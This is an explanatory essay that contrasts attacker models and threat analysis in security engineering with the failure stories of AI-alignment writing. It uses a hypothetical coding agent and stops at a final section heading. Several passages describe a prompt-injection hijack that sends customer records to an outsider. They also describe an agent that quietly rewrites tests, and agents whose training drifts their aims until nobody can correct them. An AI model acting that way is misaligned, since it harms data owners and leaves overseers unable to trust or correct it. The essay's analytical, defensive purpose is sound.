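# Two meanings of "threat model" in security engineering and AI risk writing

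## The terms needed to compare the two meanings

In computer security, a threat model usually states which attackers a system has to withstand and describes their goals, knowledge and capabilities. In writing about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, the term often means an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Security engineers and alignment researchers increasingly work on the same products, so both meanings are now used side by side, sometimes in a single document.

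A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, run commands and edit code. Companies now commonly let such agents work on their software. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, offers an "auto mode" in which software classifiers make most of the approval decisions that users once made by hand. In August 2026 it made this mode the default on most plans, as Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Suppose a company's coding agent can read the whole code base, open web pages, reach the customer database and change the program that customers use.

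A security engineer's threat model for an AI agent describes an outsider who wants customer data. He cannot log in to anything, but he can place text where the agent will read it, such as in a public bug report. In that text, he instructs the agent to fetch the customer records and send them to him. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking.

An alignment researcher asked the same question may not mention an outsider. She describes how training could reward the agent for work that looks good to its reviewers, and so give it aims that are close to the intended ones but not the same. In this scenario, the agent performs well, so the company gives it more access and checks it less. Other companies do the same with their agents, and by the time anyone recognizes the agents' aims, nobody can correct them.

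The engineer and the researcher are using "threat model" in different senses. The engineer has outlined an attacker model, a statement of the goals, knowledge and powers of the attackers a system must withstand. The researcher has told a failure story, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which is roughly what the alignment researcher Rohin Shah means by the term. Comparing the two answers requires about a dozen terms from security, safety engineering and AI research.

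### The vocabulary of attack

Most of the security terms have settled textbook definitions, and those in *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) are clear and typical. An asset is anything that needs protecting, such as information, software, hardware or computing services. For the coding agent's owner, the assets include the customer records, the source code and the passwords stored where the agent can access them.

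A security policy sets out what a system's users and programs may and may not do. The company's policy might let the agent read any file in its project but forbid it to send customer records outside the company. Van Oorschot defines security only relative to such a policy, so "the agent is secure" has no definite meaning until someone has written the rules down. In theory, the policy sorts every possible state of the system into authorized and unauthorized, and a violation is a move into an unauthorized state. If customer records leave the company, that is a violation whether a thief arranged it or the agent did it unprompted.

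A vulnerability is a feature of the system that an attack can exploit, such as a design flaw, a bug in the code or an insecure setting. The coding agent's main vulnerability is that it may mistake instructions planted in a file for instructions from its user. Another is that it holds a database password it does not need.

An attacker is a person or group who deliberately tries to cause a violation. Van Oorschot reserves "attacker" for an adversary who has already begun to act, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. In the engineer's answer, the attacker is the outsider with the bug report.

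Van Oorschot defines "threat" broadly, as any combination of actors and conditions that could damage an asset or lead to a breach of the security policy. A data thief who has noticed that the company's agent reads public bug reports is a threat in this sense. Van Oorschot adds that a credible threat needs both capable means and intentions. A thief can meet this condition, but a thunderstorm can't because it has no intentions.

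### The formula for risk

Risk, for van Oorschot, is the expected loss from harmful future events, for a given set of assets over a fixed period. The textbook formula is

R = T × V × C

where T is essentially the probability that attackers carry out a particular threat in that period, V reflects whether the system has a vulnerability to it, and C is the cost if the attack succeeds. T and V together give the probability of a successful attack. The overall risk is the sum over all the combinations of threats and vulnerabilities.

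Van Oorschot illustrates the formula with lava. Nearly any building is vulnerable to a lava flow, so V = 1, and the loss might be $100 million. But where there is no volcano, T = 0, so the risk is zero however vulnerable or expensive the building is.

Invented figures show how the formula applies to the coding agent. If the chance that somebody plants text for it in a given year (T) is 0.5, the chance that the text works (V) is 0.02, and a leak of the records would cost $10 million, then R is $100,000 a year. Removing the agent's access to the customer database would reduce V, and therefore R, almost to zero, even though the thief would want the records as much as before. Much of practical security works this way, with defenders reducing V because they can seldom change T.

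Van Oorschot warns that precise estimates of risk are rarely possible, because serious incidents are infrequent, every installation differs, and nobody can accurately predict what an unknown, intelligent attacker will do. He calls calculating annual losses from unlikely events a guessing exercise. Most practitioners settle for ratings such as low, medium and high.

That is a nuisance for the engineer but a much larger problem for the researcher. Pricing her catastrophe at $100 trillion is absurd, but if we do, R is $100 million at a yearly probability of one in a million and $100 billion at one in a thousand. The answer depends entirely on a probability for which there is no record of past cases. It is also unclear what T should stand for in her story, since it has no attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, avoids the difficulty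 by defining risk more loosely, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, without reference to attackers or vulnerabilities.

### Harm with and without an attacker

Safety engineers, who work on aircraft and chemical plants as well as software, have long used "hazard" to mean a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity, while the *STPA Handbook*, a safety-engineering manual that Eclipse quotes in its documentation, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A coding agent with permission to delete a database that has no backup is a hazard on the handbook's definition, even if everyone concerned means well. The safety engineer Leveson (2019) counts intentional losses as well as inadvertent ones, which makes security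 a part of safety.

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm under given conditions, for example, "The agent will not pass customer records to anyone outside the company, provided it has no network access." The statement "The agent is safe" doesn't qualify because it specifies neither the harm nor the conditions. A safety case is a structured argument for a safety claim, together with the evidence.

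AI researchers then divide harms by who, if anyone, intends them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as cases where the user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. An employee who tells the coding agent to write a virus fits this definition. Read strictly, it excludes the engineer's outsider, because he is not the user, who is one of his victims. A simpler definition of misuse is any harm that a person deliberately does with an AI system. This covers both the employee and the outsider, and is close to what Bengio and colleagues call malicious use.

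An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The coding agent would be misaligned if training had taught it to care about passing the tests rather than writing working code, so that it quietly rewrote the tests. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model has merely absorbed. They need a condition like this to distinguish misalignment from a mistake, such as the agent deleting a colleague's work that it believed was its own.

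A remedy for misalignment does not necessarily reduce the risk of misuse, and may increase it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, although they think better techniques could in principle avoid the tradeoff. For example, the more faithfully the coding agent does what its user wants, the more useful it is to an employee who wants to steal. A claim that a system is safe from one of these dangers is therefore not evidence that it is safe from the other.

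Many failure stories end in existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects. Shah and colleagues use a lower threshold, "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. One coding agent at one company is not a plausible cause of either. The researcher's story leads to either outcome only if it adds many more agents, extensive access and what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

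### "Threat" as attacker and "threat" as event

In ordinary English, a threat can be somebody who may do harm or the harm that may come. Van Oorschot uses the word both ways. In an example about burglary, the threat is the existence of a person with a motive to steal. One page later, Van Oorschot explains T as the probability that attackers act, but illustrates it with lava from a volcano, which has no intentions.

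Security professionals have noticed that "threat" has more than one meaning. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, written while he was in charge of the company's threat-modelling process, Shostack observes that people use the word both for the person attacking a system and for what might go wrong. He declined to impose a single definition. Official glossaries also differ. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with expertise and resources. NIST's glossary entry *threat* collects more than twenty wordings from the agency's own publications. Most of them begin with a circumstance or event, but one defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event.

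Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a threat as a potential for violation of security, which may arise from an entity, circumstance, capability, action or event. He divides threats into intentional ones and accidental ones, such as human error, broken equipment, floods and earthquakes. He also notes that in some contexts people use the word only for intelligent threats, and complains that they often say "threat" when they mean "vulnerability".

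Whether "threat" means an attacker or a bad event matters little while every bad event on the list has an attacker behind it. The engineer's colleagues will build the same defences whether she calls the data thief or the data theft the threat. The difference starts to matter when a bad event has no attacker. Someone who uses "threat" to mean an attacker must then either leave the event out of the threat model or treat the AI system itself as the attacker. Shah and colleagues treat the AI as the attacker, writing that the user is an adversary in misuse and the AI is one in misalignment. For someone who uses "threat" to mean a bad event, a threat model can simply be an account of how the event comes about, which is what the alignment researcher supplied.

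Working documents already combine the two meanings. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the section headed "Threat model" gives four reasons a coding agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects will reach. Somebody may have planted instructions in what it reads. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Only the planted instructions involve an outside attacker. A NIST notice on the security of AI agents similarly covers both hostile data and models that do harm without hostile input. Bengio and colleagues include both meanings in their definition of threat modelling, a process to find vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipate how it could be "exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm".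 The phrase "otherwise cause harm" makes the definition broad enough to include the failure stories of AI risk writing.

This wider use of the term may matter, because a tester can act directly on the engineer's answer. With the outsider's powers and no others, the tester plants text in a bug report and checks whether customer records come out. If they do, the claim that the agent withstands such an outsider is false. The researcher's answer doesn't include a test, and its later steps lie in a future that nobody can quickly stage. This difference raises the questions of what changes when "threat model" moves from security engineering to writing about AI risk, and whether a failure story can be used to test a safety claim, as an attacker model can.

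## The attacker model: goals, knowledge and powers

The tester in the coding-agent example could start work because the engineer had said what the outsider wants, what he can do and what he can't. In its strictest security sense, "threat model" means such a description. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) defines it as a description of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. Rescorla's earlier definition, in *SSL and TLS* (2001), included the attacker's resources and the attacks to expect, but not the objective.

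### What the description contains

Van Oorschot calls this description an adversary model and lists five attributes: the attacker's objectives, methods, capabilities (computing power, skills, knowledge, staff, physical access) and funding, and whether he is an outsider or an insider. An insider starts with some advantage, such as an employee's login. The distinction can be unclear, because an outsider who takes over one machine inside a company can attack the rest from there.

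Van Oorschot's textbook also lists groups of adversaries, from foreign intelligence agencies to "lesser criminals". The list includes non-malicious employees who know little about security, even though he defines an attack as deliberate. He probably includes them because they can unknowingly help an attacker, for example by plugging in an infected USB stick that the attacker left in the company's parking lot.

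Van Oorschot uses "threat model" as the wider term, covering the threats, attackers and routes of attack that a system's designers commit to defending against. He wants them to record explicitly whatever they leave out, as scope exclusions. Rescorla thought this step essential, because designers who skip it typically end up deadlocked, trying to counter every possible threat. In his example, an office has an unbreakable safe, but a hidden video camera records the papers whenever their owner takes them out, so the safe gives her little protection.

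Machine learning researchers use a tighter format. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to fool a model, calls for a description of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities (here called "powers"). NIST (2025) still classifies attacks on predictive AI by these three criteria, and by the stage at which they occur.

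Most of van Oorschot's attributes fit under the three headings. Funding matters because it buys powers, and an insider is someone with extra knowledge or access. The headings leave out methods because a thief whom the designer expects to try birthdays can change his plan more easily than he can acquire a drill.

Attacker models describe the attacker's knowledge separately from goals and powers partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from the 1880s that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Designers may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues add that such a secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A safe's combination is easy to replace, but the design of a company's AI model is not, because the company can't invent a new one every time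 an employee leaves for a competitor.

One product may need several of these descriptions. Rescorla points out that an AI system depends on parties with reason to distrust each other, any of which could be malicious: the company that provides the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, and the outside data and systems it uses. A model provider that misuses the code the agent reads would have quite different powers from the engineer's data thief, who plants text in a bug report, and a defence against planted text would not stop the provider.

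Separate descriptions also leave open what happens when attackers cooperate. CS 161's *Threat Model*, a course document for a student project on secure file storage, describes one adversary who controls the storage server and another whose access the owner has revoked. It specifies that the two do not collaborate. This restriction matters because the revoked user may remember old keys and the server's operator can see every stored file.

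### The general form of the claim

Once the designer has fixed the goals, knowledge and powers, she can make a claim of this form:

For every attacker A in the class fixed by G, K and P: Pr[A violates the policy on S] ≤ ε

S is a particular version of the system with particular settings. G stands for the attackers' goals, K for what they know and P for what they can do. A is any single attacker who fits that description, following any plan. "Pr" means the probability of the event in the brackets, which here is that A causes something the security policy forbids. ε (epsilon) is the upper limit the designer claims for this probability, and is ideally tiny.

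The attacker's goal G determines which violations count as a success for him, whereas his knowledge K and powers P limit what he can try. The developers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Carlini and colleagues note that such developers may not be interested in an attacker who gets a harmless program flagged as malware.

The template for attacker models comes from cryptography. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* calls a scheme (t, ε)-secure if no adversary running for at most time t can break it with probability greater than ε. The time limit t measures the adversary's power. In one of the book's examples, nobody could break the scheme with probability greater than 2⁻⁶⁰, even after 200 years on the fastest available supercomputer.

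The choice of t makes a great difference. By the book's rough calculation, an attacker who tries every possible 60-bit key needs about nine years on a desktop computer, but only about a minute on the fastest supercomputer of the time. The designer could honestly call the same encryption secure for a year against the desktop, but not against the supercomputer. A claim about attackers who run for five years also doesn't cover one who runs for ten.

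ε can sometimes be calculated mathematically. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, gives the example of a message authentication code, a short tag that lets someone who shares a secret key with the sender check where a message came from. The attacker may obtain correct tags for a billion messages of one kilobyte each, and wins if he can then produce a correct tag for a new message of the same length. For one standard way of making tags with the AES cipher, Rogaway puts his chance at no more than 2⁻⁵⁵, about one in 36 quadrillion, plus the chance of breaking AES itself. Confidence in the tags therefore depends on confidence in AES, which the proof does not establish.

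The words "for every attacker" make the claim much stronger than a claim of a good average record. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of producing a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. But an attacker doesn't choose his inputs at random. If he can find and submit the input that causes the failure, he will succeed every time.

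### The hotel safe

Van Oorschot gives a simple example. A guest checks into a hotel abroad, where she seems to meet a different person at the front desk every time. Her room has a small electronic safe, and she chooses the combination. After three wrong attempts the safe locks, and someone from maintenance has to reset it. She puts her money inside and goes swimming.

He gives no figures, so let us assume that the code has four digits and that she picked it at random. There are 10,000 possible codes. A thief who tries three different ones has three chances in 10,000 of hitting the right one, and he does worse if he wastes an attempt by repeating himself. The claim is then:

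For every thief who can only guess at the keypad: Pr[he opens the safe before it locks] ≤ 3/10,000 = 0.0003

The policy is that nobody opens the safe without the guest's permission, and the thief's goal is to get the money. He may know everything about this make of safe, including the lockout rule, but not the code. His only power is to try three codes at the keypad. He has no drill, ceiling camera or override code.

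Small changes to these assumptions can have large effects. Suppose the count of wrong attempts resets whenever the guest opens the safe. A thief could then make two guesses a day without triggering the lockout. After ten days he would have tried 20 codes, and his chance of success would be 0.002, almost seven times the original figure. The claim therefore has to specify how much time he has as well as how many attempts, as the cryptographers' version does.

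Assuming that the code is random is also generous. People often pick weak passwords that an attacker can guess in between a thousand and a million attempts, according to MIT's 2026 lecture notes, *Introduction*. A safe that locks after three attempts gives some protection against such guessing. But if the guest used her year of birth and the thief has seen her passport, he can open the safe on his first attempt.

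Guests forget their codes, so someone on the hotel's maintenance staff must be able to open the safe without the guest's code. The claim covers only attackers who have to guess the code, so it would remain true even if this person emptied every safe in the hotel. Van Oorschot also asks whether the guest can trust the hotel's managers to investigate, or the local police, who may be related to the owner. Under his rule about scope, whoever vouches for the safe should at least write down "staff with an override code: not covered", so that the guest can decide whether to leave her money in it.

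### An image classifier

The same form of claim applies to machine learning, though the numbers are harder to obtain. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker can often make it give a wrong label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

In a common version of the problem, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue in each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so he can move each number up or down by as much as eight steps, about 3 percent of the range. He knows everything about the model, and any wrong label will do. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, express this goal as C(x′) ≠ y, where C is the classifier, x′ the altered image and y the correct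 label. The claim is:

For every attacker who knows the whole model and changes no pixel by more than 8/255: Pr[C(x′) ≠ y] ≤ ε

The probability comes from drawing the original image at random from some collection, so ε is a share of images. Carlini and colleagues give a formula for the share that the best possible attacker could spoil:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(C(x′), y) ], taking the maximum over all x′ within 8/255 of x

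L is a penalty, which we can set to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The maximum means the attacker picks the most damaging change he can find for each image. E is the average over all images x with their correct labels y. The result is the smallest ε for which the claim is true.

Computing it exactly is usually infeasible. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with three colour values. That makes 3,072 numbers per image, and the attacker has up to 17 options for each, including no change, so a single photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. ε also has a minimum. One defence that Dong and colleagues examined, designed for the 8/255 limit, labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacker succeeds on the other 12.7 percent without changing them, so ε can't be lower than 0.127 unless the designer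 counts only images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered.

Suppose a company has somehow established the claim for a particular ε. Whether the claim still applies after a change depends mostly on whether the new attacker can do anything the old one could not.

| One change to the original claim | Does the same ε still apply? |
|---|---|
| Goal: the attacker needs one particular wrong label | Yes. Any such success would also have counted before. |
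| Knowledge: he sees only the labels that the classifier returns | Yes. He knows less than before. |
| Powers: he may change each pixel by at most 2/255 | Yes. He could already make all of these changes. |
| Powers: he may change each pixel by up to 16/255 | Unknown. He has many new options. |
| Powers: he may change a few pixels as much as he likes | Unknown. Most of these changes were off limits. |
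| System: the company retrains the classifier | Unknown. The claim was about the old one. |

None of the first three changes works in reverse. A classifier may resist an attacker who sees only its labels but fail against one who knows the whole model. Some attackers have a level of knowledge between these two. Dong and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's probabilities for each label from those who see only the final answer, and NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

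The row about a few heavily altered pixels is realistic. NIST describes how researchers fooled a classifier of road signs by putting black and white stickers on the signs. A sticker changes the pixels it covers by far more than 8/255, so the attack would not refute a claim limited to 8/255. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack that exceeds the stated limits is "not a break of the defense", though it may be important and useful research because it shows that the defence may be of limited practical use.

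The pixel limit is artificial. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but defend it because a system that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Passing the test at a limit of 8/255 is therefore only a first step toward showing that a system is secure.

### Policy and likelihood are separate questions

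The security policy, not the attacker model, specifies what the system is supposed to prevent. MIT's course notes *What is Security?* (2023) illustrate the difference with a cash machine. The attacker can insert a forged card and type any PIN, but he can't take a jackhammer to the machine. The security goal is to limit his probability of passing for another customer to at most 1/10,000, which is his chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in one try. The designers could assume the same attacker but choose a different goal, such as preventing him from ever learning a customer's balance.

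The notes also describe a case in which the goal itself was flawed. An airline let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time without a fee. One customer realized he could board his flight, then change the ticket to another flight, and keep flying for the price of a single trip. He needed no special powers, and the booking system followed its rules, but the airline had forgotten to require payment for each flight.

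A system can also fail because its implementation is faulty, even if its goal is sensible and its designers foresaw the attacker. Apple limited the number of password guesses on its iCloud service but left the limit off the login for finding a lost iPhone. An attacker could make millions of guesses a day there, according to MIT.

An attacker model also leaves out how likely an attack is. The ε in the claim is the chance that an attacker succeeds if he tries. In the risk formula R = T × V × C, ε belongs with V, the vulnerability, rather than T, the probability that somebody attacks.

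Some invented figures for the hotel show how much this can matter. Suppose the guest leaves $2,000 in the safe, a thief tries to guess the code in one stay out of 200, and a dishonest employee uses the override code in one stay out of 10,000. The expected loss per stay is 1/200 × 0.0003 × $2,000, or about a third of a cent, to the thief and 1/10,000 × 1 × $2,000, or 20 cents, to the employee. The employee attacks much less often than the thief but accounts for nearly all of the risk, and the claim about the safe does not cover him.

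So excluding something from scope does not imply that it is improbable. Designers of internet protocols usually assume that the attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end. Rescorla observed that they conventionally ignored attacks that merely shut communication down. They did this because such attacks were extraordinarily difficult to prevent, not because they thought them unimportant.

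An attacker who appears in the model isn't necessarily a likely one. Carlini and colleagues note that people may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, a favourite example in the research. They still think the imaginary attacker is useful for finding out how badly a system can behave. If a powerful adversary tries to make the car fail and can't, that is strong evidence that chance won't make it fail either.

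## Threat analysis: searching a design for what can go wrong

An engineer can also look for weaknesses without first deciding who the attacker is. She goes through the design, asks what could go wrong with each part, and writes down the answers. Security engineers call this threat modelling and often call the result a threat model, even if it doesn't describe an attacker. Threat analysis is a less ambiguous name for the search and the list it produces.

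Shostack described both usages in a 2007 blog post, *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*. He wrote that some people ask "what's your threat model" to mean "which attackers are you trying to stop?" Microsoft, where he worked, used the term to mean "which attacks are you trying to stop?" Microsoft's question suits a company that sells the same software to everyone. Its customers face very different attackers, so it is difficult to estimate the attackers' resources and motives, as Shostack noted in 2008.

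In the 2008 paper, Shostack observed that threat modelling can be a way to elicit requirements or to analyse a design. Someone who asks "what's your threat model?" wants to know what the system has to withstand, while someone who asks to see the threat model analysis wants to know what the engineers found when they examined the design. Shostack recorded both uses without choosing between them, as he had with the word "threat". In the blog post he had joked that arguments about that word kept people from getting their work done.

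### From a diagram to a list

Microsoft first documented a method for threat analysis in 1999, in an internal paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. In the version Shostack described in 2008, engineers begin by drawing a data flow diagram of the system. The diagram shows processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), external entities (people and systems outside the engineers' control) and the data flows between them. In the coding-agent example, the agent is a process, the code base and the customer database are data stores, and the strangers who report bugs are external entities. Microsoft's diagrams typically had 10 to 150 elements.

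The engineers then mark the trust boundaries, which are lines between areas with different privileges. Anyone on the internet can write a public bug report, but only a few employees and the agent can read the customer database. A trust boundary therefore crosses the arrow from the bug reports to the agent.

Next, the engineers ask what could go wrong at each point. At that arrow, text from strangers enters a program that acts on text, so they can discover the hijacking attack without first imagining the data thief. Van Oorschot recommends going over the diagram repeatedly, following a user's task or a piece of data from beginning to end. He also asks about things a first drawing may omit, such as backup copies, employees on café Wi-Fi and cleaners with access to the office.

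The engineers decide what to do about each threat. Shostack lists four options in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard defence, invent a new defence (with caution), or accept the risk. The company could take away the agent's database access, restrict it with ordinary permissions, build its own filter for planted instructions, or leave the agent as it is.

Finally, they check that the diagram matches the finished code, that they have considered every element, and that each threat on the list has a response.

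### The six STRIDE categories

The hard step is thinking of what could go wrong. Microsoft used to advise its engineers to "think like an attacker", but Shostack found that the advice meant nothing to many of them. He compares it to asking security experts to think like a professional chef. STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg devised, gives engineers six specific kinds of threat to look for.

| Category | Meaning | Example with the coding agent |
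|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a person or thing | A stranger's bug report looks like a message from the agent's user. |
| Tampering | Altering code or data without permission | Somebody edits the standing instructions that the agent reads before each task. |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | An employee has the agent delete a file, then blames the agent, and there is no log to settle it. |
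| Information disclosure | Releasing data without permission | The agent sends customer records to an outside website. |
| Denial of service | Making a service slow or unavailable | Somebody files thousands of long bug reports, and the agent uses up its budget reading them. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one was not given | A stranger who may only report bugs gets the agent to run his commands. |

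In a common version of the method, engineers consider only those of the six categories that usually apply to each type of element. For example, they check external entities for spoofing and repudiation (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*). They can still face hundreds of questions for a diagram with 150 elements.

The categories overlap, so one attack can appear on the list several times. The data thief spoofs a user when he writes his bug report, elevates his privileges when the agent obeys him, and causes information disclosure when the records leave the company. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much danger the system is in.

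*TRACE* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, criticizes STRIDE for using categories that don't identify the actor. That omission can be an advantage when analyzing an AI system, because the list of threats should also include accidental leaks.

Microsoft matched categories to elements by studying past vulnerabilities, which is a more serious limitation for new technology. Shostack did not claim that the result applied universally, and said it focused on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates. Engineers who follow it closely may overlook a type of failure that Microsoft has never had to fix.

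### Attack trees

An attack tree works backwards from the harm. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, at the top and the ways to achieve it below, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. The goal is an OR node, because any one of these is enough. An AND node requires everything directly below it. Eavesdropping to learn the combination is an AND node, because the thief must listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination.

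The leaves are the steps at the bottom, which the analyst has not broken down further. A path from a leaf to the root describes one complete attack, unless it passes through an AND node, where the attacker must also complete that node's other branches.

The analyst can also give each leaf a cost. An OR node then costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. A small tree for the coding agent, with invented figures, might look like this:

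- Obtain the customer records (OR): $5,000
  - Hijack the agent (AND): $5,000
    - Open an account and file a bug report: $100
    - Develop a text that the agent obeys: $4,900
  - Steal an employee's database password: $15,000
  - Bribe an employee who has database access: $40,000

The cheapest attack costs $5,000. If the company removes the agent's access to the database, hijacking the agent no longer works, and the cheapest remaining attack costs $15,000.

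Whether $15,000 is enough to deter anyone depends on the attacker, and the tree contains no information about attackers. Schneier therefore insists on combining trees with knowledge of the attackers' skill, access, money and tolerance for risk. He writes that organized criminals may be willing to go to jail, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. So the analyst needs an attacker model to decide which branches matter.

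If the analyst forgets an alternative under an OR node, the system can look harder to attack than it is, but never easier, because the node takes the lowest cost below it. Suppose the agent can still read an old backup of the customer records, and nobody put the backup on the tree. The thief can get the records for $5,000, as before, but the company believes he would have to spend $15,000.

### No sign that the search is finished

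Analysts regularly overlook threats. Van Oorschot describes the main output of an attack tree as an extensive but "usually incomplete" list of possible attacks, and calls threat modelling "an open-ended task". Schneier suggests showing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, but concedes that there is always a chance of missing an attack.

Shostack reported in 2007 that Microsoft's product teams had trouble telling whether they had done enough. The company had asked them to draw diagrams without telling them when to stop, and to brainstorm about threats without telling them how many to find. The checks in the 2008 method partly helped, because a team could confirm that it had considered every element. But the checks can't reveal a threat that is missing from both the diagram and the categories. In 2008 Shostack still listed what to measure in a threat model, and why, as an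 open research problem.

The search also depends on the quality of the diagram, as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University warns in its summary of STRIDE. Even with an accurate diagram, analysts who examine components one at a time can miss threats that arise only from interactions between them, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). For example, reading bug reports, querying the database and opening web pages may each seem acceptable for the coding agent, but the thief needs it to do all three.

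Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE and counted, among other things, the threats they overlooked. The method was relatively slow and prone to such omissions, according to a summary in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

Experienced analysts can also produce quite different lists of threats for the same system. Tuma and colleagues gave two teams of automotive experts a design for updating a vehicle's software through a phone app. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, while a team of four used a variant that begins with the most important assets. The team of four found twice as many high-priority threats. The team of three found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. With only seven participants, the difference may be due to the people as much as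 the method. Still, the team that finished early had missed important threats, so running out of things to do is not good evidence that a search is complete.

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports on 10 interviews with 13 security specialists from seven large organizations, held between August 2022 and February 2023. The specialists mentioned STRIDE more than any other method, though their teams did not always apply it systematically. They generally had no strict criteria for finishing an analysis, and sessions usually ended when no new threats came up or when the team had covered all the elements. The specialists agreed that teams should repeat the analysis periodically, but most teams did it only once. One specialist noticed that many people don't talk about who they are up against.

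The specialists also found it hard to show that the work made their systems more secure. One called it "an article of faith". These doubts carry some weight because most of the specialists were advocates of threat modelling. Verreydt and colleagues found them through the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which sponsored the study, and interviewed nobody from an organization that had tried the practice and given it up. There were also successes, such as at one organization where an analysis done while buying software later prevented a ransomware attack. One specialist suggested partly checking completeness by having testers attack the system to see whether they find anything that was not on the list.

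Analysts can miss threats that are new to AI products. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods adapted for generative AI to one company's system for processing customer emails and writing market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten common threats to language-model applications. All three methods revealed that attackers could corrupt the system's data, and two revealed that attackers could plant instructions in its input. None identified "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system too much freedom to act without adequate human checks. Of the ten threats, this is the closest to the alignment researcher's worry about the coding agent, which gets more access while people check it less. The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which findings matched which threats.

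### The broadest definition of threat

The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, shows how wide this usage has become. It adopts "the broadest definition of threat", which lets the people who write a standard include any concern about the system, whether they would normally call it a threat or a risk. W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed the guide, a June 2026 draft, but W3C itself has not.

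The guide's worked example is a simplified web with nine components, including a user, a browser and a web server. It lists ten threats, most of them with a STRIDE category. One is that data may change while crossing the network, "either intentionally or accidentally", so this threat doesn't require an attacker.

W3C leaves attackers out of the diagram because nobody can anticipate every attacker, and wrong assumptions about their limits could hide a vulnerability. Engineers, it argues, can describe the system completely. That last claim is too optimistic, and W3C concedes elsewhere in the guide that a diagram can never represent every element perfectly. The coding agent's language model would be a single circle, which wouldn't show how the model will respond to a particular bug report. The example also still relies on assumptions about powers, since it assumes the network administrator can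 see and alter anything on the network that lacks specific protection.

The guide also advises against exhaustive lists, because developers won't absorb a table of hundreds of threats. It says "a good threat model tells a good story", meaning that it presents a short selection of important threats in a sensible order. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) argues that companies should publish even the threats they have fully dealt with, so that outsiders can see what the designers anticipated. Publication may also reveal omitted threats. A short list is easier to use, but readers may not be able to tell whether its authors considered a missing threat unimportant or never thought of it.

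W3C defines a threat broadly, but it requires a diagram of a specific system that engineers have built or plan to build. It contrasts this with a wedding, whose risks people can analyse without modelling the venue, vendors or invitations.

A failure story also describes what can go wrong, and it doesn't need an outside attacker either. Like a path through an attack tree, it is a series of steps that ends in harm. But the engineer who worries about planted text can point to an arrow on a diagram of a product that her company already uses. The alignment researcher has no such diagram, because her story depends on future agents, many of them at other companies, with access that nobody has granted them yet.

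## The alignment sense: an account of how AI leads to catastrophe

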